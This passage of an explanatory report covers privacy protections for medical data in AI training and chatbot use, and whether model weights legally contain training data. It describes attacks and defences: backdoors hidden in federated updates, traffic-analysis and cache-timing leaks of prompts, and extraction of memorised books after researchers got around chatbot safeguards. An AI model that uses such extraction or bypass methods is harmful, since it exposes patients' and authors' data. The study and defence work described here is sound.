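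Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server, which sees only the total. Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the numbers 4, 7 and 9, each one entry in an update. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its number and the other subtracts from its own. A and B use 5, A and C use 2, and B and C use 8.

| Hospital | Its number | Masks | What it sends |
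|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 5 + 2 | 11 |
| B | 7 | − 5 + 8 | 10 |
| C | 9 | − 2 − 8 | −1 |
| Total | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the total, 20, but not any hospital's contribution. Real systems choose masks from a huge range and wrap around at the end, like a clock, so each masked number looks completely random. For a weighted average, each hospital multiplies its update by its number of letters, then masks the result.

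If C loses its connection before sending, the server receives 11 + 10 = 21. The correct total for A and B is 11, but the server's total is 10 too high because the masks they shared with C, 2 and 8, no longer cancel. Three hospitals could start again, but among thousands of phones someone always drops out. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues published a method in 2017 in which each participant splits the secret behind its masks among the others beforehand. A and B can then combine their pieces of C's secret, which lets the server subtract the 10.

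This creates another problem if C was only slow. When its −1 arrives, the server already has both masks and can work out that C's number is 9. To prevent this, each participant also adds a private mask and shares pieces of it with the others. The others help remove the private mask of anyone who finished, or the pairwise masks of anyone who dropped out, but never both for the same participant.

Small groups are still exposed, because once only A and B remain, A can subtract its own 4 from the total of 11 and learn B's number. Hiding the updates also makes poisoning easier, because the server can no longer check one hospital's update for anything strange. Participants can prove cryptographically that a hidden update is below a certain size, but a small update can still carry a backdoor.

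### Differential privacy

Even if nobody sees the individual updates, the finished model may reveal something about a patient. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, give the standard definition. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set of possible results S:

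Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can make any result at most e^ε times more likely, leaving aside the tiny allowance δ. At ε = 0 the record has no effect. At ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4, and at ε = 5 it is 148. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the training data included a certain letter, studying the model can raise that to at most 88% at ε = 2, or 99.3% at ε = 5. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually learn much less. ε adds up when the same data is reused, so two training runs at ε = 2 have a combined ε of up to 4.

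Ordinary training calculates, for each example, the change to the weights that would improve the model's prediction. The private version shrinks any change gᵢ that is longer than a limit C, adds up the changes for a batch of B examples, and adds random noise before averaging:

average change = (1/B) × [ Σᵢ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C) + noise ]

The limit stops one unusual letter from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains. In a federation, the server or the hospitals can similarly add noise to the updates. The hospital can also train a text generator privately and send the company only the synthetic letters that the generator writes. The privacy guarantee then covers anything the company does with those letters.

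### The accuracy lost

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is a one-billion-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. To dilute the noise added for privacy, Google used very large batches of about 518,000 text sequences each.

The table compares private and ordinary training. The VaultGemma scores come from its technical report, and the ordinary model in those rows is Gemma 3 1B. The GPT-J results come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026).

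| Private stage | Model | ε | Test | Ordinary | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training | VaultGemma 1B | 2 | Choosing how a passage continues | 61.0% | 39.1% |
| All training | VaultGemma 1B | 2 | Trivia questions | 39.8% | 11.2% |
| Fine-tuning | Gemma 2 2B | 5 | Whether one sentence follows from another | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | Same | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Fine-tuning | VaultGemma 1B | 5 | Same | 54.1% | 32.4% |
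| Fine-tuning | GPT-J 6B | 16 | Correct claims in articles it writes about AI | 37.7% | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-J 6B | 8 | Same | 37.7% | 31.6% |

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Privacy does not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which has a newer design and different training data. Such differences affect the fine-tuning comparisons less. The sentence test has three possible answers, so VaultGemma's score of 32.4% is no better than guessing. VaultGemma was the only model in the table with privacy at both stages.

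GPT-J had scored 32.9% before training on the new articles, so it apparently learned nothing useful from them at ε = 8. It also tended to make things up when it lacked knowledge, which would be dangerous in a medical model. Better methods recover some of the loss. Sha and colleagues raised a small model's average accuracy from 65.0% to 67.3% at ε = 5 by choosing which layers to train.

Noor and colleagues tested the protection by planting email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data, some of them 50 times, then giving each model the text that came before them. After ordinary training, Gemma 2 reproduced 88% of the details that appeared ten times. The four privately trained models reproduced none in 9,600 attempts. Limiting the size of each change without adding noise barely reduced accuracy, but it did not protect details that were repeated often. The models were small, and a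 more determined attacker might extract more.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens separately, so text that appears in many sequences gets much less protection. Google found no memorised text in a sample of about a million training passages. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) tested passages that appear at least five times in a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary Gemma 2 model.

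Hospitals have the same problem, because one patient may have many letters. If each letter is protected at ε = 2, a patient with ten letters has a combined ε of 20. Including that patient's letters could then change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 485 million, which is no real protection. The hospital should instead treat all of a patient's letters as one record, although this usually means adding more noise or using less data from each patient.

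That makes rare diseases especially difficult. Hospitals have the most to gain from training together on rare diseases, because none has enough patients alone. But Ramesh and colleagues found that a privately trained model learns a fact only if that fact recurs several times, and at stricter privacy settings the model may not learn even facts that recur often. With only a few dozen patients in the whole federation, the noise that protects them could also hide what the hospitals wanted to learn.

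## Keeping prompts and outputs private

Patients' details can also reach an AI company through the prompts people send to a finished model. If a doctor pastes a patient's letter into a chatbot and asks for a summary, TLS protects the letter only until it reaches the company that runs the model.

### The path of a query

The letter is first readable on the doctor's computer, where browser extensions and the hospital's data-loss prevention software may read it. If the chatbot belongs to an application company that rents a model from another company, the application company's server also decrypts the letter, then encrypts it again for the model provider. The table shows a typical route from there.

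| Where the letter is readable | What happens there | How long it usually stays |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A server ends the TLS connection and checks the account | Under a second |
| Safety filter | A smaller model checks the prompt, and later the answer, for misuse | Seconds |
| Model server | The model processes the letter in memory | Seconds to minutes |
| Cache | The provider stores partial results to reuse for similar prompts | Minutes to hours |
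| Logs | The provider saves the text for chat history, debugging and abuse checks | Weeks to years |
| Human review | Staff or contractors read conversations that a filter flagged, or a sample | Up to years |

The cache holds numbers that the model calculated from the letter, not the text itself. Anyone with the cache and the model's weights can still recover the text by testing which tokens produce those numbers.

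Confidential computing can stop the host from reading prompts and outputs while the filter and the model server process them. It does not protect copies that the approved software writes to an ordinary log.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who can see only the encrypted connection, such as an internet provider or another user of the same Wi-Fi, can still learn something about the conversation. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model generates it. TLS hides the contents of each packet but not its size, which is the length of the original data plus a constant. If the constant is 200 bytes, packets of 203, 208 and 204 bytes contain 3, 8 and 4 characters, which would fit "The", " patient" and " has".

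Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to turn such sequences of lengths back into sentences. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and worked out the topic of 55%.

Sending several tokens in each packet hides their individual lengths, but an observer can still see the packets' sizes and timing. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, tried to recognise one topic from these patterns. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and put each version to 28 models 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic, and tested them on versions of the question that the classifiers had not seen.

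The classifiers' scores measure how well they found the target questions without raising false alarms, with 100% being perfect. The best classifier scored at least 98% for 13 models, including some from OpenAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI. (The paper's text gives the number as 17, but its detailed results support 13.) The best scores were 82–84% for Google's Gemini models and 71–78% for Amazon's Nova models. Packet sizes revealed most of the information. With timing alone, the best scores ranged from 58% to 85%.

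A government looking for one topic among millions of chats needs a classifier that raises very few false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they calculated that a classifier could find 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

That projection is fragile. The published figures fit a test set of about 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. If the classifier had wrongly flagged just one of them, it would raise about 4.3 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, and the share of its alarms that were correct would fall to:

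0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 4.3) ≈ 4%

The test was too small to tell a perfect classifier from one whose alarms are mostly false, and McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about these projections. But they tested only single questions, and an observer who watches the same person for months could combine many weak signals.

Later work suggests the leak extends beyond one topic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted encrypted conversations into six categories, such as coding and summarising, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. For teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, accuracy reached 90.7%. The tests used open models on the researchers' own server, and every conversation belonged to one of the classifier's categories. A real eavesdropper would also see much traffic that fits none of them.

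### Padding, batching and delay

A provider can disguise the packets in several ways. The scores below are for GPT-4o mini, which stayed unusually easy to attack even with defences.

| Defence | Attack score before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each packet | 97.5% → 92.9% | A little more data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears in small bursts |
| Insert fake packets at random times | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

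Sending tokens in batches adds little delay. *TraceLab* (2026) measured a median speed of 46.8 tokens per second for Claude in coding work, so a batch of five would take about a tenth of a second. Batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models in McDonald and Bar Or's tests, but the attack still scored 83.5% against one Gemini model that sent about 55 tokens at a time.

A provider could also delay packets at random, but that slows every answer and hides only the timing, which reveals less than the sizes. McDonald and Bar Or preferred fake packets because real tokens still arrive on time. Sending packets of equal size at a fixed rate would give stronger protection but add more data and longer delays. Padding and fake packets also use bandwidth that a developer may have capped to protect its weights, so the developer should add them outside the capped network.

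The network company Cloudflare adopted random padding after the 2024 study. OpenAI followed in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. xAI also fixed the problem in August. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already batching tokens, probably for other reasons. Some other providers declined to act or never replied to the researchers.

Microsoft says in *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, that padding on its Azure service has reduced the attack to a level that is no longer a practical risk. Microsoft is assessing its own fix, but the claim is plausible because a small loss in the attack's accuracy produces many false alarms when the target topic is rare. Microsoft also suggests that worried users turn off streaming or use a VPN, which hides the traffic pattern from the local network but not from the VPN company.

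### Timing leaks from shared caches

Another customer of the same provider may be able to learn about a prompt without seeing the victim's connection. To save work, providers store the partial results the model calculates for a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the later answer starts sooner. If different customers share these stored results, a fast answer reveals that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

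For example, an attacker who knows a clinic's standard HIV referral letter could send it repeatedly with different patients' names and look for an unusually fast reply. This is difficult because a single matching name saves little time. Some services also reuse results only in blocks of several tokens, so the attacker has to guess a whole block correctly. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) points out that a correct guess is then easier to detect.

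In early 2025, *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between customers. Most providers have since separated customers' caches. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that connected directly.

The separation between customers failed when they went through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers. OpenRouter used its own account with each provider, so the provider treated all of its users as one customer. On Fireworks, the first token arrived after an average of 386 milliseconds when a prompt began like another user's, compared with 428 milliseconds when the prompt was new. Groq's replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache, so an attacker did not need to measure response times. At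 OpenAI, only 4.8% of the test prompts matched another user's. OpenRouter users could restore the separation by supplying their own account keys for each provider.

The simplest defence is to give every user a separate cache, but the system must then repeat work on text that many users share. *Mirage* (2026) describes a way to keep a shared cache by delaying suspicious requests so that they look like uncached ones. Its method adjusts the timing of the whole answer, because the model keeps generating while the first token is held back, and later tokens can reveal the delay. It does not delay ordinary users' requests.

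### How long providers keep the logs

For most users, logs are a greater risk than traffic patterns because they hold the actual text. In 2025 OpenAI normally deleted API data (prompts and answers from other companies' software) after 30 days. Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if they broke its rules, and the scores from its safety filters for up to seven years. If human reviewers had read a Gemini chat, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it.

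Business customers can often negotiate a zero-retention contract, under which the provider processes prompts in memory and does not save them. There are exceptions. Features that store files or past conversations must still save data, and OpenAI's terms in 2025 allowed it to keep images that its filter flagged as possible child sexual abuse, so that staff could review them. The contract binds only the provider, so an application company between the user and the provider may keep its own logs, as Notion's users discovered when intruders reached their chats through Fireworks.

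### The New York Times order

A court can override a deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, noted that the order covered temporary chats and paying customers' API outputs. A few days later, the court refused to narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

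Terms.Law's *OpenAI Court Case* (2025) reports that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI told EU users that it was temporarily suspending their right to have such data erased.

The duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved. It also had to continue saving chats from accounts that the Times identified, according to Particle.news' *Judge Ends Broad ChatGPT Log Retention, Keeps Targeted Exceptions in NYT Case*.

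The next dispute was about handing over chats. The Times first asked for 120 million and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI then objected to releasing even those, arguing that 99.99% of them, all but about 2,000, had nothing to do with the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers.

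eWEEK's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that Judge Wang rejected OpenAI's objections in December. A district judge upheld her decision in January 2026. OpenAI had to remove identifying details before handing over the logs, but someone may still recognise a writer after names are removed.

A provider's promise to delete a hospital's data after 30 days protects the hospital only until a court orders the provider to keep the data. A zero-retention contract is safer because the provider has no old logs to preserve, although a court could still order it to start saving new ones.

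### Deleting logs and detecting misuse

Deleting logs quickly also destroys evidence of misuse. A filter can check each prompt in memory and block an obvious request for a weapon without saving anything. It cannot easily recognise an attacker who splits a harmful project into dozens of innocent-looking questions, or a rival that distils the model through thousands of accounts. Investigators find such users by comparing logged requests over weeks.

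Providers can compromise by saving only the conversations that a filter flags, or by keeping the filter's scores and deleting the text. A reviewer may be able to tell from the scores that an account is behaving oddly, but cannot tell a criminal from a toxicologist without the text. Saving flagged text, however, means keeping some innocent users' conversations. If a hospital sends 10,000 prompts a day and the filter wrongly flags one in 1,000, the provider keeps ten confidential prompts a day. Medical questions about overdoses or infections are especially likely to be wrongly flagged.

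### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a provider run a model on a prompt it cannot read. The user encrypts the prompt and keeps the key. The provider calculates directly on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result, which only the user can decrypt. This works because calculations on the encrypted numbers carry over to the originals. If E(a) and E(b) are the encrypted forms of a and b, the provider can compute:

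E(a) ⊕ E(b) = E(a + b)

E(a) ⊗ E(b) = E(a × b)

Here ⊕ and ⊗ stand for the encrypted versions of addition and multiplication. Most language-model research uses CKKS, a scheme that gives approximate results. The approximation is acceptable because models tolerate small errors.

A model mostly adds and multiplies, but some steps need division or exponentials, which the provider has to replace with long polynomials. Each multiplication also uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further calculation, and restoring that capacity requires a slow operation called bootstrapping.

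*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for softmax, a step that turns a model's scores into proportions. For 1,024 scores, softmax took 44.1 seconds with the CKKS encryption scheme alone. Moving only the division to a second scheme, which looks up answers in a table, cut this to 22.2 seconds.

Standard homomorphic encryption hides the prompt from the provider, but it does not prove that the provider did the calculation correctly. The user still has to trust the provider to run the right model.

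### Splitting a prompt between servers

Multi-party computation divides each private number into random-looking shares and gives them to different servers. No single server can read the prompt, but servers that pool their shares can.

Suppose a model has to calculate 3x + 4y, where the private numbers are x = 12 and y = 5. The user splits each number into two shares that add up to it when totals wrap around at 100. For example, x can be split into 70 and 42, because their sum, 112, wraps around to 12.

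| | Share of x | Share of y | 3x + 4y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 70 | 38 | 362, which becomes 62 |
| Server B | 42 | 67 | 394, which becomes 94 |
| Both together | 12 | 5 | 156, which becomes 56 |

Each server works only on its own shares, and only the user adds the two results to get the correct answer, 36 + 20 = 56.

Multiplying two private numbers is harder, because each server would need the other's shares. A common solution gives the servers shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, ab, in advance. The servers then reveal d = x − a and e = y − b to each other. These reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random and secret. The product follows from:

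xy = ab + db + ea + de

Each server can calculate its share of the right-hand side. Both know d and e, so only one adds de. The servers must use a new random a and b for every multiplication. A language model performs billions of multiplications, although methods that handle whole tables of numbers at once need fewer random numbers.

### Speed compared with ordinary inference

*Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) reports that three ordinary models of about seven billion weights took 47–48 milliseconds to generate a token after 1,000 tokens of text. The homomorphic encryption results below come from *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026). The two-server results come from *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026).

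| Method | Model | Task | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 7 billion weights | One new token | 0.05 seconds | A few bytes |
| Homomorphic (*Cachemir*) | Llama 3, 8 billion | One new token | Under 100 seconds | Not given |
| Homomorphic (*TurboFHE*) | Llama 3, 8 billion | Reading 128 tokens | 94.5 seconds on one H100, 25.3 on eight | Not given |
| Homomorphic, including the choice of token | GPT-2 small, 124 million | One new token | 544 seconds | Not given |
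| Two servers | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Reading 64 tokens | 10.6 seconds | 160 GB prepared in advance |
| Two servers | GPT-2, 124 million | Reading 128 tokens | 1.07 seconds | 0.78 GB exchanged, 11.9 GB prepared in advance |

At 100 seconds per token, a model running under homomorphic encryption would take almost 14 hours to write a 500-token summary, compared with 24 seconds for the ordinary models. That is roughly 2,000 times slower, though the tests used different hardware. *ROSETTA* runs 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as *Cachemir*, but is still about a thousand times slower than the ordinary models.

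The 544-second result for GPT-2 is slower because the server also chooses each token under encryption and feeds it back into the model. This lets the user go offline until the whole answer is ready.

Inference under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) has quickly become faster. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen et al., 2026) reported processing a 128-token prompt in 366 seconds on one H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* reported doing the same in 94.5 seconds. Both results are for small models, and hospital letters are often much longer than 128 tokens.

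The two-server method is faster but moves far more data. The 160 gigabytes of random material for Llama 3.1 amounts to 2.5 gigabytes per prompt token and can be used only once. Sending it over a ten-gigabit connection would take more than two minutes, although the servers can receive it before the user writes anything.

Distance between the servers adds further delay. Ma and colleagues ran both servers' parts on neighbouring GPUs, where a small model, BERT-base, took 1.15 seconds. They projected 9.9 seconds for servers four milliseconds apart on a slower connection. Their formula implies about 1,100 exchanges, made one after another. With one server in Europe and the other in the United States, about 80 milliseconds apart, the exchanges alone would take around 90 seconds.

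But putting the two servers in different countries can make the method safer. If both are in one country, a single government may be able to order their operators to hand over their shares. Ma and colleagues assume that both servers know the weights, so the provider also needs a partner it can trust with its model. Keeping the weights secret from the partner would require splitting them too, which adds work.

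Both methods also prevent the provider from checking prompts for misuse. Ma and colleagues suggest limiting how many requests each account can send and checking answers at points where the system reveals them, but the provider can't check answers that only the user can decrypt.

For now, confidential computing is the realistic choice for a private chatbot, since it usually reduces speed by only a fraction, while homomorphic encryption slows the chatbot by a factor of a thousand. Homomorphic encryption is already practical for much smaller tasks. Apple has used it since 2024 to let iPhones look up an unknown caller's number without revealing the number to the server.

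## When a model counts as a copy of its training data

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on the hospital's letters inside Europe, then copies the finished weights to Virginia but leaves the letters in Europe. If the weights contain personal data, the company has sent patients' data abroad and must follow the European rules on transfers. Otherwise, data protection law doesn't apply to the weights.

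Copyright law raises a similar question. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) points out that if a model legally contains a copy of a book, anyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, even if nobody asks the model for the text. Under both laws, the answer depends largely on how much of the training data someone can extract from the model.

### How researchers measure memorisation

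A model has memorised a passage if training made it unusually likely to produce that passage. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checks whether it continues with the other 50 word for word.

Earlier studies estimated that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Lemley and Cooper warn that these are averages for particular models, datasets and methods. Some outputs also match training text only because the wording is predictable. Most models could complete "The patient was discharged in good" without having been trained on the letter it came from.

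In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) also tested text the model had never seen, to separate guessing from memory. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it.

| Length of continuation | Training text reproduced | Rate expected for unseen text |
|---|---|---|
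| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Nearly all the long matches were therefore evidence of memorisation, but about a quarter of the short ones were not. This makes patient records hard to test, because a name or diagnosis is only a few tokens long. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) found that as many as 90% of apparent extractions of names and similar four-token items failed a stricter test of memorisation.

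Averages also hide large differences between documents. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book when Lemley and Cooper gave it a short snippet from the opening. The same method recovered nothing close to the text of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, though Meta had also trained the model on it.

A model can also memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues found statistical evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but someone making 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book word for word. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

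1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is one in 1,000, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of success, and that many attempts take little compute. At a thousand attempts per second, reaching the same chance when p is 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

### What raises or lowers the risk

Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so a company should remove duplicate letters and paragraphs before training. Larger models also memorise more. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that each doubling in size raised the memorisation rate by a similar amount, but the rate varied widely between model families. OLMo 3 memorised less than OLMo 2 at the same size.

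Training with differential privacy lowers the risk but makes the model somewhat less accurate. It gives less protection to text that appears many times in the training data.

Commercial chatbots have filters that can hide memorised text without removing it from the weights. In 2025 Ahmed and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on the other two. Most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text.

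Someone who has the weights can try to extract training data without going through a provider's filters, as many times as their computing resources allow. Sending a model abroad therefore exposes its training data more than letting people abroad send it prompts.

### Whether weights are personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) argues from three premises that language models store no personal data.

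1. A model doesn't store its training text. It breaks "Mia Müller" into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how tokens relate to one another.
2. Personal data must relate to a particular person. A library card number does, because the library can look up its owner. A token does not, and the link between "Mü" and "ller" reflects a pattern in the language, not a fact about Mia Müller.
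3. A model that produces someone's details may have done so by coincidence. Deliberate extraction takes expertise and money, and checking the result requires the original training data. European case law disregards ways of identifying people that are illegal or take disproportionate effort.

If this is right, a company can store the model anywhere without processing personal data. Patients can request deletion of prompts and outputs about them, but not changes to the weights. A hospital can also use a model that someone else trained unlawfully, though the developer is still liable for the training.

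The first two premises would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data, because it stores a name as a series of codes for single characters, none of which relates to anyone. The file does contain personal data because of how the codes are arranged, and the same could be true of weights that reliably produce a patient's letter.

The third premise is stronger, but it depends on the model and the text. Llama reproduced Harry Potter from only a short opening, but a famous novel probably appears many times in the training data, while a patient's letter may appear only once. Extracting most letters could still take an unreasonable amount of effort.

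In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, chose a case-by-case test for whether a model is anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that encoding information as weights is not enough to make it anonymous. A model designed to imitate a particular person's voice, or to answer questions about people in its training data, always involves personal data.

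For other models, the regulator considers how likely someone is to extract personal data directly from the weights, and how likely a user is to obtain it through prompts, even by accident. Both likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data. The regulator has to consider the cost, time and technology required, and any means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The risk of theft matters because "anyone else" includes people who were never supposed to have the model.

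A model that passes is anonymous, and using it does not break data protection law even if the developer trained it unlawfully. If a model fails, another company that wants to use it should first check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

It is difficult to prove that a model passes, because failing to extract data does not show that the data are absent. Cooper and colleagues designed their test to limit false alarms, and it does not measure how much memorised text it misses. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", so two regulators could reach different conclusions from the same results.

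Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, compares weights to encrypted data and prompts to the keys that unlock them. He concludes that many current models probably contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority had rejected this comparison because no key can restore the whole training set. That is true, but a model that reproduces one patient's letter still discloses that patient's data.

Swiss law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* also treats the prompt as the means of identification, but assesses how likely such a prompt is for each use separately. The same weights might be personal data for a company whose staff ask the model about patients by name, but not for one that uses it only to sort invoices.

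### Data that only the sender can identify

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to pseudonymised data in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the list linking the codes to the people.

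The court held that the comments were personal data for the Board, but were personal data for Deloitte only if it had a realistic way to identify the people who wrote them. The Board still had to tell those people that Deloitte might receive their comments, because the duty to inform them depended on whether the Board could identify them when it collected the data.

If the hospital replaces names with codes before training, a company in Virginia might therefore not be receiving personal data, even if the model it receives repeats whole letters. This is true only if the company cannot identify the patients some other way, and a date of birth, postcode and rare illness may be enough to identify someone. The case did not concern AI models or transfers abroad, so it leaves open whether the hospital must follow the transfer rules for data that only the hospital can link to a patient.

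Regulators and lawmakers are still working on these questions. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, asked for comments on the subject in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025), months after the EDPB's opinion. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would write into the definition of personal data that the same information can be personal for one organisation and not for another.

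The Omnibus would also allow developers to use sensitive data, such as health records, to develop AI under certain safeguards. If removing memorised sensitive data would mean re-engineering the model, an explanatory recital would let the developer prevent the model from disclosing the data instead. This option only makes sense if weights can contain personal data, contrary to Hamburg's view. Hacker objects that such an important change belongs in a binding article. The Omnibus was still a proposal when he wrote in March 2026.

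### The copyright rulings in London and Munich

In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions, within a week, about whether an AI model can contain copies of the copyrighted works it was trained on. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The training had taken place outside the UK, so Getty argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The High Court disagreed, because an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and it found that Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works".

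The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. The regional court held that the weights were a physical copy of the lyrics, which users could perceive indirectly by entering a prompt. EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted this exception for preparing the training data, but not for lyrics left in the finished model, because those copies no longer served any analysis.

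The courts disagreed partly because the evidence differed. In the Munich case, ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, whereas the London court found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures. A British court could still reach a different result for a model shown to reproduce a work.

The Munich court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court compared memorisation to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but is still a copy. The court also found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying songs for training in the United States. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

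Higher courts may change these results. OpenAI's case was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty's appeal, which went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. A ruling along those lines would settle responsibility for outputs, but not necessarily whether the weights count as a copy.

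American courts had not decided by the summer of 2026 whether a model counts as a copy of its training data. Lemley and Cooper expect them to treat a model as a copy only of works that are easy to extract from it, which would make Llama a copy of Harry Potter but not of *Sandman Slim*. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, though he had no clients when the article appeared.

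### The American chatbot example

A US rule that keeps bulk sensitive data from China and certain other countries does not address what weights contain. *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives an example in which a US subsidiary of a company based in a restricted country trains a chatbot on Americans' health data in bulk. The chatbot can reproduce those data when asked, and the subsidiary sells subscriptions to it worldwide, including to its parent company.

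The rule treats this as selling the data, even though the licence covers only the chatbot and no weights have to leave the United States. The subsidiary breaks the rule if it knew or should have known that customers could extract the training data, and it cannot protect itself by choosing not to test the model. Licensing a chatbot does not by itself give access to the data, so licensing a similar model that revealed none of its training data could be legal.

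### One model under each approach

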